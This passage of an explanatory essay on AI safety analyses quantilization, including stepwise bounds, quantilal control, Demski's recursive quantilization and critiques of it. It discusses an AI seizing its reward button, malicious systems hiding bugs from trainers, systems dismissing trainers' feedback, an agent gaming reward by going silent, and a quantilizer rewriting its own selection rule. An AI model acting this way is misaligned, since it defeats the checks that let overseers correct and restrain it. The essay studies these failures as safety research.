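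Reasoning steps are not independent, because earlier steps change the situation for later ones. A version of the bound still holds if the base distribution is safe in every situation, meaning that after any possible history, one more draw from it would do an expected harm of at most b. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q at each step then does an expected harm of at most b/q per step and kb/q over k steps. With twenty steps, b = 0.001 and q = 0.5, the limit on total expected harm is 0.04, which is twice the base process's limit of 0.02 rather than a million times it.

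The words "after any possible history" matter because they can force b to be much higher than the base process's actual rate of harm. Consider an agent that takes two steps. The base distribution opens a company's live database in 1% of first steps. Once the database is open, 1% of second steps delete data, and no data can be lost otherwise. The base process therefore deletes data once in 10,000 runs. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% at each step can open the database in 10% of runs and delete data in 10% of those, or once in 100 runs. The harm is additive, since all of it happens in the second step, but it still rises by a factor of 100. The bound still holds, because b must be at least 1%, the rate at which the base distribution deletes data once the database is open. But the quantilizer can do much worse than the base process's actual record, which looks good mainly because the base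 process rarely opens the database.

Anyone using step-by-step quantilization must therefore show that the base distribution is safe in situations it seldom reaches on its own. Observing it on ordinary tasks gives little evidence about those situations. Quantilizing once over whole traces doesn't require this, because its bound refers only to how often the base process does harm overall.

Additive bounds also control only the average cost. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), a paper on choosing series of treatments, proves that two strategies can have the same distribution of costs at every stage but different chances of exceeding a total budget. The proof uses two stages that each cost 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average total is 1 whether the stages are independent or always match, but the total is 2 a quarter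 of the time if they are independent and half the time if they match.

This matters for harms that occur only past some threshold. If a password has two halves and an agent leaks each one half the time, the average number of leaked halves doesn't show how often an attacker gets the whole password. The paper notes that one way to handle such thresholds is to keep a running total of the cost and treat it as part of the agent's current situation.

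### Quantilal control

Quantilal control is a form of quantilization for choices that affect one another. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gives a way to calculate its policies exactly in a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with a finite number of states. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. Each state has a reward, and under the usual geometric discount, the weight on each step's reward is a fixed fraction of the weight on the previous step's.

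The agent also has a trusted reference policy, which serves as the base distribution. The harm is assumed to be a non-negative penalty for each state, added up over time with the same discount as rewards. The penalties can be unknown, as long as the reference policy's expected total penalty is at most 1, a limit that only fixes the unit of measurement. The agent then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result under any penalties that meet this condition.

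Let Z(s) be the discounted share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, and let Z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. The worst case puts the entire penalty on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference policy. The agent therefore maximizes

Σ Z(s) R(s) − η × max over s of Z(s)/Z₀(s),

where R(s) is the reward of state s and η is the weight given to harm. The largest ratio is the cost factor again, applied to time spent in states instead of to the probabilities of traces.

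According to *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an agent is a quantilizer if it can choose any distribution over options and maximizes expected score minus a multiple of the logarithm of this largest ratio. In a Markov decision process, its choice of distribution is limited because it has to travel through some states to reach others. A quantilal policy therefore doesn't necessarily amount to sampling from a top fraction.

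Although the agent considers the whole process at once, with a geometric discount some best policy is stationary, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. Kosoy computes it with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints keep these shares consistent with the transition probabilities and rule out states that the reference policy never visits. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilal control is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning in the same model.

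Quantilal control also handles the database example correctly. If one state represents deleted data, the two-step quantilizer reaches it 100 times as often as the reference policy, and the formula's penalty reflects a ratio of at least 100. Treated as two separate quantilizers, the steps would each have shown a factor of 10. Because the formula compares total time in each state, it accounts for early choices that lead to danger. The reference policy also needs to be safe only on average over the whole process, not in every state.

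### Whether reasoning steps fit the assumption

Quantilal control ignores anything the states leave out. In Taylor's trading example, suppose the state records only the latest trade. The reference policy spends half its time in each of the two states, so no policy can have a ratio above 2. By this measure, an agent that spells out the hostile program is no worse than one that buys a share every minute. If the state instead includes the whole recorded string, the completed program is a state of its own. Its ratio can be as high as 2^1,000,000, so the agent will avoid it. But the model then has more than 2^1,000,000 states, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would take too long to run.

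A similar problem arises with reasoning. One step might list the software on a server, another might identify a flaw in one of the programs, and a third might write code that exploits it. A penalty on each type of step would miss the harm, because security staff do all of these things for good reasons and the danger lies in the combination. The obvious remedy is to include all the previous work in the state, which also fits how language models work, since each new step depends on the whole transcript so far. However, with ten possible computations at each step, there are already 10^20 traces of twenty steps. Because the transcript keeps growing, states never repeat, and each one belongs to a single line of reasoning. Limiting the ratio for every state then means limiting it for every trace, so quantilal control again becomes a single choice over whole traces.

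A designer could look for something in between, such as a short summary of which systems the agent can access and what sensitive information it has gathered. The agents that Dahal and colleagues describe already keep an account of their progress. Such a summary would make the calculation feasible if the harm depended only on what the summary records and if each summary contained enough information to predict the next one. To meet the first condition, designers would have to know in advance which combinations of access and information are dangerous. The calculation also requires the transition probabilities between summaries. Nobody has these for a language model's reasoning, but designers could estimate them by sampling if there were few enough possible summaries.

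Some harms easily meet the assumption, such as computing time and money, which add up across steps. Accidents that a single step can cause, such as deleting a file, are also manageable, because the probability that at least one step causes an accident is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each step. Step-by-step quantilization is reasonable for these harms if the base distribution is safe after every history. It offers little protection against harmful plans that an agent assembles from individually harmless steps, and reasoning is especially good at producing such plans.

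### Ranking traces before they are finished

Quantilizing over whole traces takes a lot of computation, because nobody knows how good a trace is until the agent has run it. To keep the best of twenty traces of twenty steps each, an agent has to run 400 steps and discard 380 of them. If it drew two candidates at each step and kept the better one, it would run only 40 steps. The discarded traces may also do harm while they run.

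Published work on sequential tasks often quantilizes over complete policies. Carey scores whole episodes and ranks existing recordings of people playing a game or controlling a simulated body. The number of recordings limits how strongly one can select. Carey's pinball data contain 380 games, so the top 5% is only 19 games. An agent facing a new problem has no such recordings of its own reasoning, so it has to generate lines of reasoning or predict how they would turn out.

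*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent that picks one policy at random and keeps following it. In some states, the observed reward is wrong and the true reward may be zero. The agent considers only policies that collect a good observed reward from many different states, called supporting states, and it favors policies with more of them. If each policy earns an average observed reward of at least 0.8 and 5% of the supporting states are corrupt, the agent's average true reward is at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, whichever states are corrupt. The guarantee depends on the reward being spread out. Under weaker assumptions about the environment, there may be no qualifying policy unless the required reward is close to zero. The bound is then weak, although the paper shows it is still better than what an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can guarantee.

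Rohatgi and colleagues study a way to choose step by step and still get the right distribution over whole sequences. Their method can be adapted to quantilization as follows. Let V(h) be the probability that the base process, continuing from a partial trace h, would finish with a trace in the top 5%. Before the first step, V is 0.05. The agent then chooses each step with its base probability multiplied by the ratio of V after the step to V before it. If three steps raise V from 0.05 to 0.15, then to 0.6 and then to 1, their factors are 3, 4 and 1.67, and the product is 20. Every trace in the top 5% has this same product, and every other trace has probability zero, so the agent is an exact quantilizer over whole traces without ever running a trace and discarding it.

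This works if all the randomness lies in the agent's own choice of steps, since an agent cannot adjust the probabilities of what an outside tool returns. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can also be exponentially faster than running complete traces and rejecting most of them. However, they note that V, the true value of a partial sequence, is typically intractable to calculate, so in practice developers train a model to estimate it.

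Small errors in the estimates can build up. In one example, an agent writes a sequence of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, aiming to avoid *c* and otherwise choose at random. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the agent picks *a* about 52.4% of the time instead of half the time. The error is hard to notice in a short sequence, but over 10,000 letters it adds about 238 *a*'s, nearly five times the standard deviation expected from chance.

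Such errors also affect a quantilizer's guarantee. If an agent keeps a fixed fraction at each step, its product bound holds even if the scores are nonsense. The much better bound of 20, for an agent that chooses its steps using estimates of V, holds only if the estimates are exact. If each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.1 in either direction, the bound for a trace of twenty steps rises from 20 to about 900. This is still far below a million, but it depends on accuracy that would be hard to verify.

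Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the problem with an algorithm, VGB, that can backtrack. It treats partial sequences as branches of a tree and moves through the tree at random, either adding a step or erasing the last one. When the estimates are accurate, the two moves are about equally likely partway through a sequence. VGB balances the moves so that completed sequences appear in the correct proportions even when the intermediate estimates are imperfect. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, accuracy does not deteriorate with length. In tests on balanced brackets and on generating test cases for Python programs, VGB reproduced the desired distribution better than simpler methods did.

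Quantilizing by backtracking would require a reliable score for finished traces and a good estimate of the score that puts a trace in the top 5%. The agent might have to run some traces to the end to get that estimate. Backtracking also assumes that the agent can undo a step, which it cannot do once a computation has sent a message or changed a file.

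## The view that every level should be quantilized with a learned safe distribution

The guarantees so far depend on a base distribution that someone already trusts, and such distributions are hard to find. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, proposed that an AI should learn its base distribution, which he calls the "safe distribution", from people. But learning is itself a search, and a system that searches as hard as it can for the best fit to people's feedback may exploit mistakes in that feedback, just as it might exploit a badly written objective. Demski would therefore quantilize this search too. That requires another base distribution, which the AI must also learn by a quantilized search, and so on without end. Demski calls this scheme recursive quantilization.

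### Learning the base distribution

Demski first described the idea in July 2018. At the lowest level, the agent chooses among plans. One level up, it looks for a distribution of plans that its utility function evaluates correctly. Above that, it looks for a distribution over such distributions, containing only ones that the level below can evaluate correctly. The agent starts out very unsure which distributions are safe, so it barely optimizes at first. By default it asks people questions, favoring questions that would settle the most important ambiguities.

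No agent could learn infinitely many distributions separately, so Demski wanted to use a single distribution at every level. It would capture something like the human sense of a "non-fishy" way of doing things. A search that relies on deceiving the supervisor is suspicious whether the agent is looking for a plan or for a way to evaluate plans, so what the agent learns at one level could apply to the others.

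In ordinary metareasoning, designers end the regress by fixing a rule at the highest level. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski explains why he would rather not fix one. People cannot write down their values well enough for a machine to optimize them. If the machine learns those values instead, people have to specify how it should learn, and a mistake there can lead it to manipulate the people it learns from. If it also learns how to learn, people have to specify yet another objective. Each step seems to help, but Demski does not expect people to produce, at any level, a function that is safe to maximize. He starts from quantilizers because they never rely fully on their score.

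### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Demski also wants people to be able to correct how a system thinks, because some faults don't show up in its answers. Suppose a system learns to predict the rewards its trainers give it. In the most accurate model, reward comes from the button the trainers press, and a system with this model may try to take control of the button. The trainers would prefer it to believe that reward reflects what they value, but they can't teach it this through rewards, because the unwanted model predicts every reward correctly. They need a way to tell the system directly that this way of thinking about reward is wrong.

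Such feedback also has to generalize, since nobody can inspect every line of thought. Deleting bad hypotheses one at a time does not generalize, even to similar hypotheses. Suppose a system gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first two are harmful in almost the same way. If a trainer deletes the first, the system rescales the others to 0.5 each, which makes the second harmful hypothesis more likely. Demski notes that the same problem occurs in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every possible program. Deleting one program raises the probability of others that begin the same way.

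One remedy would be a second system that learns from such cases which hypotheses to reject. Demski objects in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) that nobody would judge the second system, whose own hypotheses may be just as harmful. He wants trainers to be able to criticize every part of an AI that can change its behavior, including the parts that judge other parts.

In recursive quantilization, a value function can score a candidate's reasoning as well as its answer. It could therefore reward a computation for including a safety check that the usual value of computation would penalize.

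### A distribution that quantilizing leaves unchanged

*Learning Normativity* formalizes the idea. The options are programs or neural networks, each of which supplies a value function, a base distribution over other such objects, a value of q, and an output such as a plan or a piece of text. Each quantilization uses the value function of one object, the base distribution of a second and the q of a third. The result is another object of the same kind. The user can take its output as the answer or feed the object into a further quantilization.

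Demski suggests deriving q from the estimated chance of catastrophe under the base distribution and the level of risk people will accept. If the chance is one in 100,000 and people will accept one in 1,000, q can be as low as 0.01.

Repeated quantilization builds a tree, because each object comes from three others, each of which came from three more. The aim is a stationary distribution, meaning that drawing three objects independently from it and quantilizing gives a result with the same distribution. Adding levels then doesn't change the distribution, so it can represent infinitely many levels.

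Many distributions have this property, including some that are useless or harmful, so the system has to learn which starting distributions lead to good ones. When a trainer labels an object as bad, the system lowers the probability of every starting distribution that tends to produce it. It cannot assess starting objects one at a time, because they interact. Demski compares this to flipping a coin twice and checking whether the results differ. They never differ if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but they differ half the time if the coin is fair. Learning this way would take an enormous amount of computation, because the system would have to build large trees many times.

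Demski also found a security problem. If most of the starting objects are malicious, they could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs, and then disappear from later levels. Trainers who searched the final distribution for the malicious objects would not find them. The trainers could delete malicious objects from the starting distribution, but the system would not generalize from those deletions, because no higher level selects the starting objects.

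Another weakness is that the model permanently fixes the meaning of each piece of feedback. A system that became better at understanding people could not reinterpret what they had told it earlier. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, adds that a process that judges itself depends heavily on its starting beliefs. Nothing guarantees that all such processes reach the same conclusions.

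### A tree of question-answering systems

In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski replaced these objects with question-answering systems. A user can ask such a system for a plan, a way to score other systems, or a safe distribution over other systems. People supply the first base distribution and the first value function. Demski leaves open whether q should stay fixed or come from another system.

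In a later round, for example, the procedure draws two systems, X and Y, independently from the previous round's distribution. X supplies a value function for scoring question-answering systems, and Y supplies a safe distribution over them. With q = 0.05, the procedure could draw 1,000 candidates from Y's distribution, score them with X's value function, keep the best 50 and pick one at random. Repeating this with fresh pairs produces a new distribution of systems. Because the full procedure is slow, developers train a model to imitate the new distribution, and the next round draws X and Y from that model. If scoring a candidate means running it, a harmful one may do damage before the round is over.

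No system evaluates itself in this arrangement. X and Y come from separate branches of the tree, so X may catch mistakes that Y missed. They are not fully independent, though, because both descend from the same human data and the same first value function. A flaw in the data or that function could cause the same errors in both.

The bound on harm holds within each round, but only relative to Y's distribution. If that distribution is dangerous, the result can be up to 20 times as dangerous. After the first round, the guarantee no longer depends directly on the distribution that people supplied.

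People influence the process mainly through the data they provide, such as ordinary questions and answers, systems they have labelled acceptable or bad after examining the code, and examples of reasoning in which they have marked the bad steps. This feedback is taken literally in the first round. In later rounds it may be interpreted more intelligently, for instance by recognizing a trainer's mistake. People can still use the first round to rule out a behavior and any system that fails to penalize it.

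In practice, trainers would add feedback between rounds. A system that has already gone through several rounds may dismiss the new feedback because it is sure the trainers are wrong. Demski expects that, early in training, developers would often have to restart from scratch with the new feedback included.

The training procedure resembles iterated amplification, in which an AI learns to imitate a person who can consult earlier versions of the AI. Having a person make the final decision at every stage is plausibly safer, but it may limit the AI to strategies that people can devise. Recursive quantilization can replace human ways of reasoning with better ones.

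*Value Learning in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) compares ways for an AI to learn values when no fixed set is correct. It rates recursive quantilization as the most promising but likely to be hard to implement. The comparison assumes that each level of the tree improves on the one before, but Demski is much less sure of this.

### How quickly the guarantee can disappear

*Recursive Quantilizers II* ends by doubting whether quantilizers are the right starting point. If the base distribution has a chance c of producing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's bound allows a chance of c/q in the first round, and each further round can add another c/q. After enough rounds the total passes 100%, and the bound no longer limits the risk.

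Mistakes can also carry over to later rounds. If a round draws a system with bad values as X, it will probably select another bad system. That system may then supply the value function or the base distribution for a later round, and the procedure won't necessarily correct the mistake.

Each system depends on two systems from the round before, each of those depends on two more, and so on, so a system from round n depends on 2^n − 1 selections in total. If one catastrophic selection is enough to spoil the result, the chance of a bad system is at most (2^n − 1) × c/q. The table compares this bound with the simpler sum for c = 0.000001 and q = 0.01, assuming that every base distribution the systems propose is as safe as the first one.

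| Round | Counting one selection per round | Counting every selection in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.31% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 10.2% |
| 14 | 0.14% | over 100% |

Without that assumption, only the product rule for stacked choices remains, and the cost factors of just three rounds multiply to 100^7.

Later rounds have to correct inherited mistakes to keep the risk under control. Demski describes the goal as a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which the process moves toward good systems even after a bad draw. In a simple model, a new system is bad only if at least one of its two inputs was bad and the round failed to correct the problem. If 1% of the previous round's systems are bad, at least one input is bad about 2% of the time, so correcting half of these cases would hold the rate at about 1%.

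If each round corrects 60% of the bad systems, their share falls by about a fifth per round and approaches zero. If each round corrects only 20%, their share rises to 75% and stays there. In both cases, further quantilization eventually stops changing the share, so reaching a stationary distribution is no evidence that the systems are good.

Good systems may also be too rare for a quantilizer to find safely. To stay in the basin, each round must select a system that fits the human data well, and such systems could be a tiny fraction of the base distribution. Demski expects many rival systems with different values that are just as coherent and as good at passing those values on. Suppose one candidate in a billion is good and ten in a billion are rivals. To have a reasonable chance of drawing the good one, q must be around one in a billion. The bound on the probability of catastrophe, c/q,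 is then 10, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

The quantilizer may still avoid the rivals, because they fit the human data badly and an accurate value function would rank them low. But safety then depends on the value function being accurate, as it does for a maximizer, and quantilizing adds no guarantee.

### Whether the risk can shrink fast enough

Demski's main reply is that the risk might fall from round to round. Better value functions would detect catastrophes more reliably, so later rounds could select against dangers that earlier rounds could avoid only by optimizing weakly. The risks could then add up to a small total even over infinitely many rounds. If the first selection has risk r and each later one has a fraction f of the risk before it, the total is

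r + rf + rf² + … = r/(1 − f).

With r = 0.01%, halving the risk each time gives a total of 0.02%, and reducing it by a tenth each time gives 0.1%. If the risk stops falling at any value above zero, the total grows without limit.

This series includes only one selection per round and omits inherited mistakes. A system from round 10 depends on 512 selections from the first round alone. If each carries a 0.01% risk, together they can contribute a risk of 5.1%, even if every later selection is perfectly safe. Later rounds therefore have to correct old mistakes as well as make fewer new ones. If they correct 60% of inherited problems and the new risk halves each round, the chances of a bad system total at most 0.1% over all rounds. Demski concedes that it is unclear how to argue that value functions and base distributions would improve enough.

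*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar risk budget to self-improving AI. The system it describes changes itself only after a statistical test certifies an improvement, and it spreads a fixed allowance for error over all the tests it will ever run. An allowance of 5%, for example, could give 2.5% to the first test, 1.25% to the second and so on. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%. Stricter tests miss more real improvements or need more evidence, and any test certifies improvement only on the measure it uses.

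A shrinking budget may also stop improvement. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that accepts or rejects changes. The probabilities of accepting a dangerous change must add up to a finite total, and the probabilities of accepting a good one must add up to infinity, so that improvement never stops. The paper proves that these conditions can be incompatible. Its strongest result covers risks that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p, where n is the step number and p > 1. Halving the risk at each step meets this condition.

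The conflict can arise from the same kind of ratio that appears in the cost bound. Suppose no evidence is more than 100 times as likely for a good change as for a dangerous one. Then a gate can be at most 100 times as likely to accept a good change as to accept a dangerous one. If the probabilities of accepting a dangerous change add up to 0.01 across all proposals, the probabilities of accepting a good one add up to at most 1. Even if every proposal were good, the system would accept at most one improvement on average, however long it ran.

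Demski's reply can still hold if the evidence keeps improving, so that the ratio of 100 rises over time. The ability of each generation of systems to recognize danger would have to improve quickly enough to keep up with its shrinking allowance. The improvement need not go on forever, because the process is supposed to settle at a stationary distribution, but it has to go far enough before then.

### Staying close to the current system

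Demski later suggested a base distribution that contains only small modifications of the current system. Quantilization would then improve an existing system instead of having to find a good one among all possible neural networks. This could work even if good systems are far rarer than bad ones overall, as long as small changes to a good system are rarely catastrophic.

That neighborhood is hard to define. A small change to a network's weights might reverse its values. Comparing two systems' answers is more informative than comparing their weights, but it is harder to sample systems whose answers are similar. Even one changed answer can do great damage later. For example, a system might answer almost every question as before and keep its value function nearly intact, yet choose a successor with reversed values.

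Demski therefore considers also comparing the answers of each system's successors, and of their successors. Each extra generation makes a random catastrophe less likely but makes sampling harder. The first system would also have to be in the same format as its successors, probably a large neural network, although ordinary code would be easier to build.

Many small changes can still add up to a large one. One commenter compared the scheme to evolution, in which an organism cannot change itself arbitrarily but there is little limit on how much a species can change over many generations. Measuring distance from the original trusted system would prevent such drift but would also limit how much the system could improve.

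Demski's stopping rule addresses drift in another way. Each new system must be better than the current one and all earlier ones, and the process stops when it cannot ensure this safely. For example, if only 3% of nearby systems score higher than the current one, q can be at most 0.03, and quantilizing can multiply expected harm by up to 1/q, which is at least 33. The process stops if that would exceed the acceptable risk.

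Demski also considers requiring a new system to improve in several respects at once, such as giving better answers to test questions, reasoning more safely, and proposing better value functions and better base distributions. This makes selection much stronger. If a fifth of nearby systems improve on each of these four measures, and the measures are independent, only one in 625 improves on all of them. A quantilizer that keeps only those systems could cause up to 625 times the expected harm of picking a nearby system at random.

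One could also require each system to halve the chance of catastrophe, which would give the geometric series with f = 1/2. But the earlier systems have to estimate that chance, and Demski warns that one bad estimate in the chain could itself be a catastrophe.

Requiring improvement has a similar weakness. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that accepted updates can raise a bounded score in every round while the true score falls. It also proves that if proposed updates can refer to themselves, no test that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject every other update. Limiting the evaluation and the number of proposals makes such a test possible, but only for the bounded score.

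### Whether people can give feedback at high levels

People have to supply the first value function, and it has to be good enough for later systems to build on. In 2018, Demski doubted that people could judge much beyond the lowest levels. To evaluate a distribution over plans, someone would have to look at typical and unusual examples, make sure they are representative, and check that the code behind them is not pursuing a goal of its own. Distributions over distributions are even harder to evaluate, and Demski thought useful feedback on them would require a massive advance in tools for understanding AI systems.

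Rohin Shah of the Alignment Newsletter raised the same problem in comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. Shah doubted that people could give good feedback on reasoning at arbitrarily high levels, because when they think about abstract rules, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case.

Demski agreed that this is a significant barrier but replied that people need not give feedback at every level. If they teach the system at a few levels not to manipulate people, it may apply the lesson at the rest. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* treats this sharing of lessons between levels as essential, because a system that is very unsure how to learn can hardly learn anything. Uncertainty at the higher levels would therefore spoil learning at the lower ones.

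Shah then asked why a system should handle feedback at levels where nobody gives any, and whether a version that stops at level five would be enough if people could give none at level six or above. Demski answered that it depends on why they can't. If they cannot keep that many levels in mind, the system should reason as if it had received the feedback they would give with better working memory, but it might learn to imitate their confusion instead.

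Demski also explained how a correction could spread. If a trainer corrects a third-level judgment, systems that make the same mistake will score worse in the next round. The correction is also an example of good fourth-level judgment, because the fourth level evaluates the third, and therefore an example of what the fifth level should approve. A neural network uses many of the same internal parts at every level, so training at one level affects the others. This is a good reason to expect some transfer, but it does not show that the transfer would be accurate at levels where nobody can check it.

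Shah and Demski also disagreed about the order of feedback. Shah worried that the first pieces of feedback would determine how the system interprets the rest, making an early mistake permanent. Demski proposed restarting training whenever people add feedback, so that the first round always uses all of it and the order doesn't matter. He acknowledged that constant restarts would be impractical. Shah was not persuaded, and they stopped discussing it without agreeing on what the proposal implied.

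Much of the disagreement concerned how ambitious a safety method should be. Shah would accept a method that works for systems well beyond human ability, as long as developers can notice when it starts to fail and then fix it. For example, an AI could fall back on a safe default in any situation not on an approved list, and developers could extend the list over time. Demski questioned whether developers would know how capable a system is, and so whether their tools were still adequate. He conceded that recursive quantilization might need a first system so good at judging reasoning that building it would already require a way to align superhuman AI.

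Demski has since pursued the idea of giving feedback on reasoning, but without quantilizers. In *Complete Feedback* (2024), he argues that trainers should be able to make any change they want to a system's hypotheses, because more limited feedback can never rule out every harmful hypothesis. He considers this necessary but not sufficient for safety, since the trainers still have to recognize harmful hypotheses and give feedback against them.

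## The view that quantilization is the wrong tool for choosing computations

Recursive quantilization struggles because good systems may be so rare that a quantilizer has to select very strongly to find one. A more basic objection is that quantilization restrains a capable agent less than it seems to, especially when it chooses what to compute. A short instruction can start an enormous search, and an agent that can rewrite itself may drop its random selection rule. On this view, designers would do better to limit how much the agent thinks.

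### Measuring selection in bits

One argument against quantilizers is that they perform about as well as a maximizer limited to strategies it can specify in log₂(1/q) bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so ten bits can single out one option among 1,024. The argument assumes that a strategy that takes n bits to specify has a base probability of about 1 in 2^n. This would be roughly true if the base distribution produced strategies by running random computer programs, since each extra bit in a program halves the chance of generating it at random.

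The best n-bit strategy then has a base probability of about 2^−n. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2^−n of the distribution does at least as well, because everything it keeps is either that strategy or one that scores at least as high.

Conversely, a maximizer with slightly more than n bits can reach the same top fraction of the base distribution as the quantilizer. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator draws a fixed list of strategies from that distribution. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top 2^−n, so the first one that does probably appears within a small multiple of 2^n entries. Specifying that strategy by its position takes about n bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the list.

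MIRI had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and was not satisfied with that approach. If a quantilizer is roughly a maximizer with a restricted output, the same doubts apply to it.

The comparison is consistent with the cost bound. A maximizer that only considers options with a base probability of at least q also satisfies the bound, since it raises the chosen option's probability by a factor of at most 1/q. The objection is that the bound gives little protection against a very capable agent.

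The argument is most informative about very strong selection, because the fixed number of extra bits matters less as q shrinks. If there are 20 extra bits, then at q = 1/1,024 the argument shows only that the quantilizer does no better than a maximizer with about 30 bits, and it sets no useful lower limit on what the quantilizer can do. At q = 2^−1,000, the extra 20 bits hardly matter.

### A short description of a large search

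A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 applies at most ten bits of selection, which may seem too few to be dangerous. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 bits to spell out, its base probability is about 2^−1,000, and the quantilizer can raise that to at most 2^−990.

But an agent that chooses computations can find the plan without spelling it out. The instruction "search every plan and take the best" might take only ten bits in a language with a built-in search command, so the base distribution would produce it about once in 1,024 draws. If the search also has the highest estimated value, the quantilizer runs it every time, and the agent carries out the harmful plan if that plan has the top score.

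The bound on actions still holds, but it allows the quantilizer to take the harmful plan with certainty. The base process runs the same search once in 1,024 draws, so it takes that plan with probability at least 1/1,024, and the bound is 1,024 times that probability. As in the earlier example of search widths, most of the danger comes from the base process.

Each extra bit needed to describe the search halves its probability. The table assumes that the search has the highest estimated value.

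| Bits to describe the search | Base probability | Probability at q = 1/32 | Probability at q = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 32 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 32 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 30 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 1 million |

An agent with access to software tools can start an existing planner with one command. If one in a thousand computations in the base distribution is such a command, running one takes about ten bits of selection, far fewer than writing a planner from scratch would take.

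Bits also add up across stacked choices, so ten choices at q = 1/2 provide the same ten bits.

### Whether imitating people helps

Random programs make a poor base distribution. Almost all random commands to a humanoid robot would make it twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to get anything useful done. The main reply to the bits argument is to quantilize over imitated human behavior instead. If people operating the robot with a joystick make coffee about half the time, a quantilizer that samples from the top 25% of their attempts would make coffee more reliably than they do.

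Here the number of bits measures how unusual a behavior is for people, not the length of its description. Keeping the top 25% of attempts takes two bits. The robot behaves like an imitator of humans whose random seed comes from a superintelligence that can output only two bits, and two bits are unlikely to turn ordinary coffee-making into a catastrophe. But different computations can produce the same behavior, and the two-bit limit doesn't cover the computation that ranks the attempts. A powerful ranking system might affect the world in another way, such as through a flaw in its own hardware.

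The imitation itself also has a problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that seeks reward while staying close, in KL divergence, to a model that predicts what trusted people would do. An ideal predictor gives some weight to every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen, and more weight to shorter ones. One such explanation is that people will carry on as before until some event that has never happened, and will then search for whatever earns the most reward. Because the event hasn't happened yet, past data fit this explanation as well as the simpler one that people will just carry on as before. It gets less weight only because it takes longer to describe.

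If the extra description takes D bits, the second explanation keeps at least 2^−D times the weight of the first. Cohen and colleagues show that D depends on the complexity of the reward, the event and the targeted level of reward, and includes a small constant for the search code. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to come, and it helps extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

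Their theorem is about KL divergence, but its proof also applies to quantilizers. After the event, the near-maximizing policy makes up at least about 2^−D of the predictor's distribution over policies. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2^−D of that distribution therefore does at least as well as that policy, even if the people it imitates would never act that way.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model much weaker than current ones. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model. They capped the agent's KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A quantilizer with q of about 1/22,000 has a divergence of 10 nats.

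The agent learned to say nothing because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent could switch to silence early in the conversation, and with 10 nats it was moderately successful at doing so. Most of the divergence came at the start, because continued silence is easy to predict once it has begun. Making conversations longer under the same total limit did not make silence less frequent. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

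Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from real human behavior than from the model's imitation of it. The experiment supports the claim that imitators allow simple behavior that people would not show. It did not test whether near-maximizing policies are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The agent also had only a KL limit, which is looser than a quantilizer's cap.

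One proposal is a more cautious imitator that gives each action its lowest probability under any plausible explanation. Suppose three explanations of how an analyst works assign probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65 to checking the logs; 0.30, 0.39 and 0.25 to reading the manual; and 0, 0.01 and 0.10 to running an exhaustive search. The imitator uses 0.60, 0.25 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 15% of the time. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the real analyst, so a quantilizer's cap on each action's probability relative to the imitator also holds relative to the analyst. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator with a practical amount of computation.

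### Whether a quantilizer stays a quantilizer

The bits argument assumes the selection rule is fixed, but a capable agent might change it. In the ten-option example from the first section, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected score of 8.6, and a maximizer scores 10. One of the available computations might be to replace the random choice with the top-ranked option. If the agent estimates the value of this replacement by the scores it would lead to, the replacement will rank near the top.

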